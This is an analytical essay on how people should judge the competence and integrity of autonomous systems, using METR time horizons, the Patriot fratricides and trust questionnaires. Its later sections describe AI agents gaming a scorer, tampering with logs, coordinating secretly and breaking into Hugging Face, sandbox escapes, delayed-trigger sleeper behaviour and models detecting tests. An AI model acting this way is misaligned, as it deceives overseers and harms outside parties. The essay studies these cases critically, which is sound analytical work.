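If a failure loses 99 times what a success gains, the threshold success rate is 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99. If it loses only 1.86 times as much, the threshold is 1.86/(1.86 + 1), or about 0.65. Devitt imagines a robot that picks capsicums and drops one in ten. Its success rate is 0.9, so the same robot passes the lower threshold and fails the higher one.

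Devitt then imagines engineers adapting the same robot to lift children out of a boat, and says that dropping one in ten would be "absolutely unacceptable". But the formula assumes that doing without the robot does no harm, which is rarely true in a rescue. If the only other rescuer is an exhausted swimmer who would lose two children in ten, the robot is the better choice. The gains and losses are the same whoever does the lifting, so only the success rates matter, and 0.9 is more than 0.8. The robot's success rate is unacceptable only if someone else could do better, or if the children are safe where they are.

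Higher thresholds are also harder to test. A machine that succeeds 65% of the time would pass seven trials in a row only about 5% of the time, so seven flawless trials are fairly good evidence that a machine's success rate is above 65%. Equally strong evidence of a success rate above 99% would require 299 flawless trials. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a 99% time horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

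We can still get a rough idea of what a 99% horizon might look like. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four, then on the kind of curve that METR fits, its odds of success on a task that takes a person t hours are 16 to t. That gives even odds at 16 hours and four to one at four hours. The delegation rule is to delegate when the odds of success exceed L/B. The person who faces a loss of 1.86 can therefore hand over tasks of up to about 8.6 hours, while the person who faces a loss of 99 has to stop at 16/99 of an hour, or just under ten minutes. If the 80% horizon is three hours instead of four, the second person's limit falls to less than four minutes.

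The ten-minute figure is unreliable because it comes from extending a curve far beyond the success rates that METR reports. It also depends on METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models without this assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty. If he is right, a five-minute task is not much safer to hand over than a half-hour one, and someone who needs 99% reliability can't get it just by keeping tasks short.

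### From test tasks to real work

A success rate from a test helps the person who delegates only if her task resembles the test. METR lists the ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work, and *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, uses that list to criticise METR. A computer can score every task, few tasks make the agent economise on a limited resource, few penalise mistakes heavily, and none involves working with another autonomous agent. That last difference may matter most for human-autonomy teams, because an autonomous scout that is excellent alone might still send its report too late for the pilot to use.

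Naam used data on real work that Google and OpenAI released in 2026 to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. He estimates that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate these horizons by factors of 41 and 33.

Some of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who already knows it might need only a tenth of the time. That would leave a factor of three or four to explain, which is much smaller than Naam's headline figure but still large for anyone deciding what to delegate. His figures also depend on his own adjustments and on the companies' estimates of how long the work would have taken. They are probably most useful as a reason not to assume that a test result will hold on the job.

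### From one skill to another

A pilot who works with a human scout often has to judge whether he can do things she has never seen him do. She has seen him count trucks in photographs, so she assumes he can also tell when a photograph is too blurred for counting. This is usually safe, because people tend to acquire these abilities together and because she knows from her own experience that the second is easier.

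A machine may have learned to count trucks from thousands of sharp photographs. Unless its training also included blurred ones, with some penalty for guessing, there is no guarantee that it will report a bad picture, and it might return a confident count instead. The pilot could reasonably assume that a person who can count trucks would also report a bad picture, but would be wrong to assume this of the machine.

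An AI agent's success rate can vary widely between related tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working inside the company succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of tasks that involved launching a training run, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A manager who watched an engineer monitor training runs very well for a month would probably let the engineer launch one, but a manager who reasoned the same way about an agent would be giving it a task that it fails without help about two times in three.

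The tasks in one category may be longer or harder than those in another, and OpenAI gives no matching figures for people, who might also do worse at launching runs than at watching them. So although the agents are uneven, these data alone don't show that people are more even.

Even in people, skill at one thing doesn't guarantee skill at another, and a fine surgeon may run a department badly. Devitt herself cites research suggesting that people treat competence as domain-specific, even when judging other people. But we have a lifetime's knowledge of which human skills go together. We mostly lack that knowledge about machines, and what we learn about one model may not hold for the next. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours doubled, from 23% to 46%, so what someone had learned in March about which tasks to delegate would have been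 out of date by autumn.

Machines may be strong at tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes evidence that fits this prediction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

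But OpenAI's figures fit the rule less well. A computer can check code more easily than whether a message is clear, yet the agents did far better at communication than at writing code to run models. Perhaps the coding tasks were harder, or the code had to work with a large existing system that the agents didn't understand. Either way, the rule isn't reliable enough for a pilot to risk her life on, and she would do better to find out how the scout performs at the particular task she needs.

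### The Patriot missile system

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire missiles at them. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the jet appeared to be heading for the battery. The crew had very little time to decide, and they fired. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

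In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado reported that the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had poor information about what else was flying. The system also received no identification signal from the Tornado, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

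The Patriot's capability depended on the task. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the system's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success but found serious weaknesses in its ability to tell friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The board also observed that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. That way of working suits a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by thousands to one.

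The ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles strongly affects how far an operator should trust a classifier's alarms. Suppose a classifier mistakes one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile and never misses a real missile. If 4,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every missile, it will produce four false alarms for each correct one, so an operator who sees the word "missile" on the screen should think it probably wrong. (The numbers are invented, apart from the rough size of the ratio.) The same classifier, with the same capability and error rate, would deserve her trust in a war where most approaching objects were missiles.

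The Patriot is closer to automation than to the autonomous systems in the rest of this discussion, and several things besides misplaced trust contributed to the loss of the Tornado. We also can't be sure how much the crew trusted the computer and how much they were following their training with only seconds to act. Still, the army had built a high level of trust into its procedures that the Patriot's performance at classifying aircraft did not justify, and this could happen without anyone believing that the machine cared about its operators.

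### Machines that are better than people

Devitt worries about machines that are too competent as well as those that, like the Patriot, are not good enough at one of their jobs. She proposes that if integrity stays constant, trust rises as an agent becomes more competent, peaks at human-level competence, and then falls as the agent's abilities go beyond what people can understand. She says the idea needs empirical testing, but she thinks the burden is on developers of autonomous systems to show how trust could survive once competence passes the human level.

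Devitt's main example is the second game of the 2016 Go match between Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind. AlphaGo's 37th move made no sense to expert players at the time, but it turned out to be very strong. She says that Lee could not have trusted the move when it was played, because he had no way to judge whether it was competent. He knew how to judge a human opponent from the opponent's teachers and style of play, but none of that helped with AlphaGo.

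The example is an odd one for trust because Lee was AlphaGo's opponent and was not relying on it. If he had been its partner, he would have had a problem, because a brilliant move and a blunder can look the same to someone who understands neither. Suppose a program makes 1,000 moves, of which ten are errors and ten are brilliant, and only those twenty look wrong to an expert. The program is right 99% of the time, but only half the time when its move looks wrong. An expert who needed a 65% chance of success could sensibly follow the program in general but refuse to follow it on those twenty moves. So a person might have good reason to hesitate over a particular decision by a machine that she knows to be better than she is.

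That differs from trusting the machine less because it is better. Devitt's own chapter seems to contain a counterexample. She notes that people follow Google Maps without knowing how it works or how traffic affects its directions, and that this doesn't seem to bother them. No human navigator could take account of the traffic on every road in a city, so if trust peaked at human competence, we would expect people to be warier of Google Maps than of a friend who knows the area. Calculators are a clearer case. They have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, and hardly anyone trusts them less for it.

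These probably differ from move 37 in how easily people can check the results. A driver finds out within the hour whether she has arrived, and she has usually arrived many times before, whereas a Go player may wait fifty moves to find out what a stone was for. Systems that outperform people often make decisions that are hard to understand and slow to verify, but not always, and a less competent system can be just as opaque. The hill that Devitt plots against competence might therefore reflect how well people understand the system.

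The chapter contains another tension. Devitt observes that people demand more competence from machines than from human operators, and she cites the alarm over the first death in a Tesla on autopilot, at a time when human drivers were making fatal errors of perception every day. If people hold machines to a higher standard, a machine that drives exactly as well as a person should get less trust than the person, and trust in it should keep rising for some way past the human level. Trust could still peak, but at a different level of competence for machines than for people.

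Her supporting evidence is indirect. She cites an argument by Michael Smithson, in the same volume, that people are averse to systems that contradict their own forecasts and trust a system less if they don't know all the ways it can fail. Both tendencies could make people distrust a superior machine, but they apply equally to an inferior one. She also mentions operators of automated oil drills, some of whom stopped supervising the system while others ignored it and made their own decisions. Sophisticated machines seem able to produce too much trust as well as too little, which a single curve can't easily describe.

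A proper test would have to vary competence separately from how well people can follow the machine's decisions. Researchers could give people advice from systems that are worse than, equal to or better than a human expert, and make some of the advice at each level easy to understand and some of it hard. They could also vary how soon people learn whether the advice was good. If Devitt is right, trust should fall once systems surpass the human expert, even when the advice is clear and feedback is quick. If comprehension is what matters, trust should fall only when the advice is hard to understand, and at every level of competence.

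Devitt's claim is partly about what people ought to do, which no experiment could settle. She imagines AlphaGo as a platoon commander who orders soldiers to a place that makes no sense to them and seems to put lives at needless risk. She thinks they ought not to trust it, even if it has proved more competent than human commanders. This does not necessarily conflict with the delegation rule, which favours whoever has the higher chance of success. The rule depends on the chance of success for this order, in this place, and the commander's record may come from very different battles. An order that looks senseless is some evidence that the machine has met a situation it can't handle. The soldiers may also suspect that the order makes perfect sense as a means to an aim for which the commander is willing to sacrifice them, and more evidence of its competence would not reassure them about that.

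## What integrity means for an autonomous system

The soldiers who suspect that a machine commander would sacrifice them doubt its integrity, the other half of Devitt's model. Roger Mayer co-wrote the 1995 definition of integrity as adherence to principles that the trustor accepts. Singh and Mayer's *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* applies that definition to AI and adds that the trustee has to follow the principles consistently. A smuggler who never betrays a partner is consistent, but this gives a customs officer no reason to trust him, because the officer doesn't accept his principles.

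We learn most about people's integrity when they could gain something by dropping their principles. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, cite the philosopher McFall's idea that a person of integrity is not prepared to do certain things. They also cite a review of the philosophical literature that found five senses of "integrity": wholeness, consistency between words and actions, consistency in adversity, being true to oneself, and moral behaviour. Some of these are too easy for a machine to satisfy, since even a pump is true to itself.

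Devitt reports research suggesting that a single failure of integrity can end trust in a way that a single incompetent act doesn't, and that people generalise about integrity from one domain to another. If the scout misses a truck in a forest, the pilot trusts its vision less in forests. If it crosses a border against orders and leaves this out of its report, she has reason to question every report it has ever sent. Whether she should question them depends on what "integrity" means for a machine. It could mean any of four things, and a scout could have one without the others: the integrity of the people who made it, conformity to stated rules and to the authority it has been given, honesty about its limits and actions, or stable dispositions that work like motives.

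### The integrity of the makers

Devitt suggests that integrity may matter in the engineers, designers and companies behind a system but "not be crucial for the systems themselves". On this view, it is enough if they can honestly tell experts such as regulators how the system works. The idea is attractive because engineers clearly have principles and can break them, so nobody has to ask what a machine's principles would be.

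It also often directs attention to the right people. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, assume that AI agents are designed systems without what they call higher-order goal autonomy. They point out that such agents may have goals, such as profit, that serve the designers and not the team. An insurer's software built to keep payouts low is an example. The claimant's objection is to the insurer's principles, and she would find nothing resembling greed in the software itself.

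Singh and Mayer go further and locate integrity in the technology and the organisation together. They accept that describing a complicated machine as if it had beliefs and intentions can be useful shorthand, but warn that this hides what people and organisations contribute to its behaviour. Their example is a rental car, which may be built by one company, owned by another, operated by a customer and maintained by a contractor. A scout involves at least as many parties. If a mechanic signs for an inspection he never did, the pilot is at risk even if the manufacturer and the air force have been scrupulous.

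To judge the makers' integrity, we would want to know whether the company published its failures before anyone else found them, and whether its test results match those of outsiders who had nothing to gain. Devitt thinks that trust in complex systems has to rest on groups such as regulators, manufacturers and operating staff, since no single person can vouch for every part. Relying on these groups is more demanding than going by reputation. She wonders whether drivers who trusted Tesla's autopilot were partly judging the company's integrity through the personality cult around Elon Musk, but enthusiasm for his other projects, such as colonies on Mars, is poor evidence about a car's software.

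Makers can fail this test even when the machine does exactly what its programmers intended. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. A machine that learned from data can also misbehave even though its makers pass the integrity test. An honest manufacturer is more likely to notice the problem and warn the pilot. That helps her a great deal, but she still needs to know what this aircraft will do.

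### Rules and authority

A second possibility is that a machine has integrity if it obeys its rules and stays within its authority. If the scout has orders not to cross a border, it doesn't cross. This is the easiest kind of integrity to check, at least in simple cases, because someone can write down the rule, record the aircraft's position and compare the two.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) uses two scales to rate incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. One, overreach, measures how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond the scope and boundaries that the user intended. This includes getting round a safeguard or acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have. A scout that drifts over the border because its satellite navigation has failed breaks the rule without overreaching. Its position alone wouldn't distinguish this from a knowing violation, so investigators would need to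 see whether the software had the correct locations for the border and itself when it chose the route.

Rules fail when they don't fit the situation. Devitt imagines a storm that leaves a branch across a road with double yellow lines. A careful driver checks that the way is clear and crosses the lines to get around it, and we don't blame her. An autonomous car that never crosses the lines would be stuck, but one that may cross them when necessary has to know what counts as an obstruction and as safe, and nobody can write all of that down. A machine can also obey a rule literally and still defeat its purpose, as when a scout that may not cross the border gets a second drone to cross it instead.

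We don't admire perfect obedience in people, either. Devitt notes that soldiers have a duty to disobey an obviously unlawful order. An aircraft that obeys whoever holds the controls has no more integrity than that person, and it would also obey an enemy who captured the controls.

A machine that may disobey when its own judgement tells it to is safe only if that judgement is sound, and people are still trying to find out whether it is. Until they know, an obedient machine may be better to build because its mistakes are easier to predict and stop. Conformity could therefore be a sensible aim for engineers, even though it leaves out much of what integrity means in a person.

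### Honesty about limits and actions

The pilot also needs the scout to tell her what it can't do and what it has done. METR's other scale, deceptiveness, concerns the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or erasing records. A scout can overreach without deceiving the pilot, for example by crossing the border and reporting it. It can also deceive her while staying where it belongs, if it skips a valley and claims to have searched it.

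Honesty differs from accuracy. If the scout attaches 90% confidence to its reports and only 70% turn out to be correct, its confidence is badly calibrated, but it may be reporting exactly what its software calculated. It would be dishonest if its software calculated 70% and it reported 90%. Checking old reports against the facts will reveal the gap in either case, but only comparing them with the scout's internal records will show whether it was dishonest. The best evidence of the scout's actions is a log that a separate system keeps and the scout cannot edit.

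Even without any intent to deceive, honesty is also difficult because the system's computations can be hard to explain. Devitt asks how engineers could communicate complex computations to operators who aren't equipped to follow them. A complete account of why the scout ignored a shape under some trees might involve millions of numbers. If the scout instead reports that the shape "looked like a boulder", the pilot can use the explanation, but it may correspond only loosely to what the software did. She has to accept some simplification, and a misleading explanation can look much like a simplified one.

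### An experiment with calorie estimates

Mehrotra and colleagues tested what happens when an AI assistant expresses integrity in its explanations. Their analysis covers 160 people, mostly in their twenties, in four equal groups. In each of 15 rounds, participants looked at a photograph of a dish and picked one of four calorie counts. The assistant then gave its own answer with an explanation. Participants ticked a box if they thought the assistant could estimate better than they could, and chose whether to submit their own answer or the assistant's. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, and the top scorers had a chance of winning a €15 voucher. At the end of each round, participants saw the correct answer and could adjust a trust meter from 0 to 100.

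The assistant was wrong in the same four rounds for everyone, and only the explanations differed between groups. The baseline explanation named the source of the data and gave a total. The honesty explanation began with a statement that honesty is important, then gave the assistant's confidence and its reasons for doubt. The transparency explanation included a commitment to transparency and described how the assistant had reached its answer, with a picture. The fairness explanation included a commitment to being unbiased and described possible bias. For one curry, it noted that the people who had labelled the ingredients all came from Western populations and that none was listed as a chef.

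The researchers counted trust as appropriate in a round if the participant favoured a party that did at least as well as the other and then chose that party's answer. They put a round in a separate category if the participant favoured one party but chose the other's answer. If the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one, they called this inconsistency with a good outcome. Adding those rounds to the ones with appropriate trust shows how often people chose an answer at least as good as the one they rejected.

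| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Chose an answer at least as good as the other |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 71.8% |
| Transparency | 41.0% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 77.0% |

Only the fairness explanations had a statistically significant effect on appropriate trust. The right-hand column, which is calculated from the paper's figures and not reported in it, makes that effect look smaller. Most of the improvement came from a fall in lucky inconsistency, from about 33% of rounds to 22%. People who read the fairness explanations were more likely to act on their stated opinion of the assistant, but only slightly more likely to end up with the better answer. Over-trust rose from 5% to 9%, though that difference could easily be chance.

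Honesty was the only type that had a significant effect on trust meter ratings. In the paper's regression, people in the honesty group rated the assistant about eight points higher than the baseline group did after a wrong answer, and about three points higher after a right one. This could be reasonable, because someone who warns us that she may be wrong deserves to lose less credit when she is. But the honesty group was hardly better than the baseline group at knowing when to trust the assistant. One participant trusted it because it "mostly talks about being honest" and seemed to be so, but a dishonest assistant could give the same impression.

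None of the assistants had more integrity than the others, because they all used the same image classifier and the researchers wrote the explanations around its output. The experiment therefore tested the effect of expressing integrity, and provides very little evidence of how people respond to a machine that has it. The labels also overlap, since admitting that no chef had checked the ingredients is also being honest about one's limits. The fairness explanations may have worked better because they gave people a specific weakness to think about, whereas the honesty explanations mostly gave a confidence level. The fairness explanations were also longer, at about 130 words against 55 for the baseline, but the honesty and transparency explanations were nearly as long and didn't have the same effect. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length and style may have contributed.

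The pilot would probably find it more useful for the scout to say "I have rarely seen this kind of forest in winter" than "I value honesty". She can check the first statement against the scout's training record and use it to decide where to be careful.

### Dispositions that work like motives

One scout might stay on its side of the border only because the ground station would override it if it strayed. Another might stay there even if the ground station lost contact. Their flight records could be identical, but the pilot needs the second one in case the radio link fails. The two scouts differ in disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across many circumstances, including some that haven't come up yet.

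Devitt illustrates the idea with film robots, including WALL-E, whose trustworthiness might lie in virtues such as helpfulness, and EVE, whose programming makes her obey directives. In 2018 she thought engineers had developed little that deserved to be called a motive or a character. Today's AI agents pursue goals through long series of steps that no one has planned for them. For prediction, it is enough that something in the machine makes it pursue the same kind of end in different situations, whether or not it can have motives in the full sense.

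METR evidently finds the idea useful. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after several incidents in which agents misbehaved, METR called on AI companies to find out what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The article puts "motives" in quotation marks, which seems appropriate.

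Good evidence of a disposition would come from situations in which breaking the rule is advantageous and nobody appears to be watching. It would also come from changing small details that shouldn't matter. If the scout respects a border drawn in red but ignores one drawn in blue, it has learned to respond to red lines rather than to borders. Researchers can also study how the machine was trained and try to identify the internal processes that produce its choices, though this is still difficult in large neural networks.

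Dispositions can fail by being narrower than they look, as with the red line, or by changing. Gupta and colleagues expect that if an agent is designed to learn from its human collaborators, both they and its designers will shape its goals. A scout that has spent a year with a reckless squadron may therefore no longer have the dispositions it had when it passed the tests. A software update can change them within a minute. A disposition can also be stable but bad, like a dedicated thief's.

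Integrity in this sense may not carry over from one domain to another either. People expect it to, and with other people they are often right. But a coding agent might be honest with a customer's money and still cheat on its own tests, if its training punished theft and happened to reward passing the tests by any means. A manager who found it cheating would have reason to check the accounts, but she couldn't conclude much about them from the cheating alone.

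### What becomes of benevolence

Devitt's model drops benevolence as a separate component but keeps some of the idea under motives, since she writes that trust depends on beliefs about the other's benevolent motives. Dropping the separate component makes the model simpler, but it also makes it harder to express the idea that a trustee may be good in general and bad for the person who trusts it.

Singh and Mayer give two examples of how someone can judge a system's integrity and benevolence differently, both about banks that use AI to decide on mortgages. In the first, the system favours married applicants over single ones. A married couple who think this unfair may see the system as benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity. In the second, the system favours groups who have been underrepresented among borrowers. An applicant from outside those groups may approve of the principle but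 recognise that it works against him, and so see the system as having high integrity and low benevolence.

The pilot could be in his position. Suppose the air force has instructed its scouts to put the mission before any single aircraft, and she agrees with the policy. Her scout spots a missile battery that threatens her, but a warning would reveal the position of a larger force, so it stays silent. It has followed a principle she accepts, obeyed its orders and told no lies. A human wingman might have warned her anyway, because he was her friend. The scout would get the top rating under a model that covers only competence and integrity, but she would have been badly wrong to think it was looking after her.

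One could defend treating benevolence as part of integrity by saying that the scout's priorities are just another principle. Engineers or commanders chose them, the pilot can ask what they are, and once she knows, there is nothing left for benevolence to explain. Mehrotra and colleagues set benevolence aside for a more practical reason. Benevolence, as Mayer describes it, grows out of an emotional attachment that builds over time, and most dealings between people and AI agents are short.

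Singh and Mayer keep a weaker form of benevolence. They define it, following a study of trust in government that Mayer co-wrote, as the extent to which the trustee takes into account the interests of the trustor and of people like her. A loan applicant can ask how far a bank does this even if he has no personal relationship with it. The pilot can usefully ask the same question, as long as she doesn't take a favorable answer as a sign of affection. A model with two components can work for machines if "integrity" includes a clear statement of whose interests come first when they conflict. Otherwise, people are likely to assume that an honest and principled partner is also on their side.

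### What a clean record can establish

Passing hundreds of tests without a violation is weaker evidence of a machine's integrity than it seems, even though testing is the obvious way to check.

Suppose that a machine breaks a rule with probability p each time it acts, and that each occasion is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the highest violation rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time, so it satisfies

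(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

The 299 flawless trials needed to show 99% reliability are one case of this rule. Similarly, 300 clean trials are consistent with a violation rate as high as 3/300, or 1%. A busy software agent might take 30,000 actions in its first weeks of use, and at that rate it would commit 300 violations. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials don't rule out 1%. Testers would need 90,000 clean trials to lower the bound to one expected violation in 30,000 actions.

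The same arithmetic applies to a robot that drops capsicums, but the problem is worse for integrity because a single violation can do far more harm. One concealed border crossing can start a war. The trials also have to give the system some incentive to break the rule. If all the scout's test flights took place far from any border, 300 clean flights would not test whether it respects borders. The trials have to be independent, too. If testers ran ten scenarios thirty times each with small changes, they might have closer to ten trials than 300, and ten clean trials are consistent with a violation rate as high as about a quarter.

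All of this assumes that the machine will behave in use as it did in testing. Devitt challenges that assumption with an argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. If that date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Our observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two statements imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

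Devitt imagines malevolent programmers who build a robot that behaves well in hundreds of real situations and thousands of simulated ones, becomes deeply embedded in society, and then switches to its secret objective on a date they have chosen. She compares it to an undercover agent. No amount of good behaviour before that date could expose it, because a robot that is good and a robot that is good only until the date are both certain to have a clean record before it. Each clean trial therefore leaves the odds between the two unchanged, whether there are three trials or ninety thousand.

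A friend could be grue too, and undercover agents have fooled people for decades. But we have grounds for thinking grue friends are rare. Pretending for years is hard work, few people have a motive for it, and most of us have seen our friends tired, drunk or frightened, when pretending is harder. In software, a delayed switch needs only a line of code and takes no effort to maintain. Engineers can read a machine's code, though, while nobody can read a friend's mind. That advantage shrinks when the behaviour comes from a neural network, where a trigger could be spread over a vast number of learned values.

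The trigger can be any difference between testing and use that a machine can detect, not only a date, as the Volkswagen case illustrates. AI models can now detect such differences without anyone programming them to. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. After the training, the models did this far less often in tests. But they also wrote more often in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests, and they could behave worse outside the laboratory than the results suggest.

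Because of this evaluation awareness, testers can't treat their trials as a random sample of what the model will do later. The awareness doesn't prove that the model has something to hide, since an honest employee also drives more carefully with an examiner in the car. A partial remedy is to sample actual use. If auditors choose 300 of an agent's real actions at random, inspect the complete records afterwards and find nothing wrong, the 3/n bound holds for that period of use, even if the agent can recognise tests. But the agent must not be able to falsify the records, and the audit can't rule out a later switch. It may also come too late for the pilot, who needs to know about tomorrow's flight before she takes off.

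### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published a report on the incident in August. According to the report's opening statement, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

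According to Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at Redwood, the agents found a way to cheat on the entire test within four hours. They then spent days working out how to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Some 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. METR found that about 700 took part in the attack.

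At least one agent judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and decided not to participate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes its reasoning. A reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

Other such incidents have been reported. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described its own agents escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

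It is natural to call these failures of integrity rather than competence, and the Hugging Face case gives the best grounds for doing so. The agents went outside the limits of their task, continued for days, and tried to alter the records. One agent refused, which shows that at least one of them could recognise what was wrong and act on it.

This could be seen as a failure of capability, because working out where a task ends is a skill and the agents may have been bad at it. The test required them to find ways into computer systems, so they had to distinguish the systems they were supposed to attack from those they weren't, over days of work and while other agents were posting plans that treated the attack as normal. An agent can be very good at finding weaknesses but poor at keeping track of which systems they belong to, which would be another example of the uneven abilities that make machines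 hard to judge. The refusal is evidence against this reading but doesn't refute it, because one agent's success at a task doesn't show that all the others could do it.

On the third reading, the fault was in the specification, meaning what people had asked for and rewarded. The agents were being tested, and they did what would satisfy the test's scorer. This reading fits METR's conclusion that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked, although early accounts said they had broken in to steal the solutions. The tampering with logs is ambiguous, since an agent might alter a log to get its answer accepted without intending to deceive a person. If OpenAI's training had taught the agents that a high score was all that mattered, they were following the bad principles they had been given.

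But instructions can never list everything that is forbidden. We expect a decent employee to fill the gaps in ways her employer would accept, and this is part of what we mean by integrity. A flaw in the specification can therefore explain why an agent was tempted without explaining why it gave in. The readings may also be true of different agents, since some of the 700 may have understood that they were attacking an outside company and others may not have.

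To partly separate the explanations, researchers could describe the action to a fresh copy of the agent, outside the task, and ask whether it would be allowed. A wrong answer would point to a lack of capability. They could also repeat the task with an explicit prohibition. If the agent then complied, the original specification was probably at fault. An agent that knows the action is forbidden, has just been told so and does it anyway has failed in integrity, at least in the sense of having the wrong dispositions. However, a model might well recognise a repeat of a famous incident as a test.

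Outsiders also depend on the makers for the evidence, so even their judgment of an agent's dispositions depends on the integrity of the company that built it. OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing more that was important to the conclusions. This is reassuring, but readers have to take it on trust. One commenter on the report objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

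OpenAI didn't have to decide which explanation was right before it held GPT-6.1 Astra back, because a model that exceeds its authority is dangerous for any of these reasons. The decision is also some evidence about the company, which gave up a product launch, although it also had its reputation and possible legal trouble to consider. Repairing the model does depend on the explanation, because each cause needs a different remedy. Clearer instructions will help if the old ones were at fault, and practice at recognising boundaries will help if the model couldn't recognise them. If the fault is in the model's dispositions, the same practice could produce a model that recognises boundaries and still crosses them.

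## Measuring trust in machines with questionnaires about people

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to find out whether people trust a machine because of its capability and integrity. They can't observe trust directly, so they write statements such as "The system is reliable", ask people to rate how much they agree with each one, and average the ratings. Each statement is called an item, and a set of items meant to measure the same thing is called a scale.

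The choice of items can determine whether trust in people and trust in machines look alike. Suppose a pilot rates a human scout and a machine scout from 0 to 7 on twelve items, six about how well the scout does its job and six about its goodwill. She gives the human 6 on every item, but gives the machine 6 on the job items and 0 on the goodwill items because she thinks it makes no sense to call an aircraft kind. She seems to trust the two scouts equally if only the job items are counted, but across all twelve items the human averages 6 and the machine 3.

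Suppose each scout misses a missile battery. The pilot lowers the human's rating by a point on every item, including the goodwill items, because she wonders whether he cared enough to look properly. She also lowers the machine's ratings on the job items by a point, but its goodwill ratings are already 0 and can't fall further. The human's average falls by 1 and the machine's by only 0.5. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that trust in machines is harder to damage, although both scouts' ratings fell equally on the items the pilot thought applied to both.

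Researchers disagree about whether each kind of agent needs its own measure of trust. Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert set out both sides and see no compelling reason to prefer an agent-specific measure until evidence suggests otherwise. A shared questionnaire at least makes comparison possible, but the pilot's ratings suggest that researchers should compare people and machines item by item before averaging the ratings.

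### Jian's scale

In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published what is probably the best-known scale of trust in automation. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 technical report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, describes the work behind the scale. They objected that researchers had taken their questions from theories of trust and nobody had tested whether trust in machines resembles trust in people.

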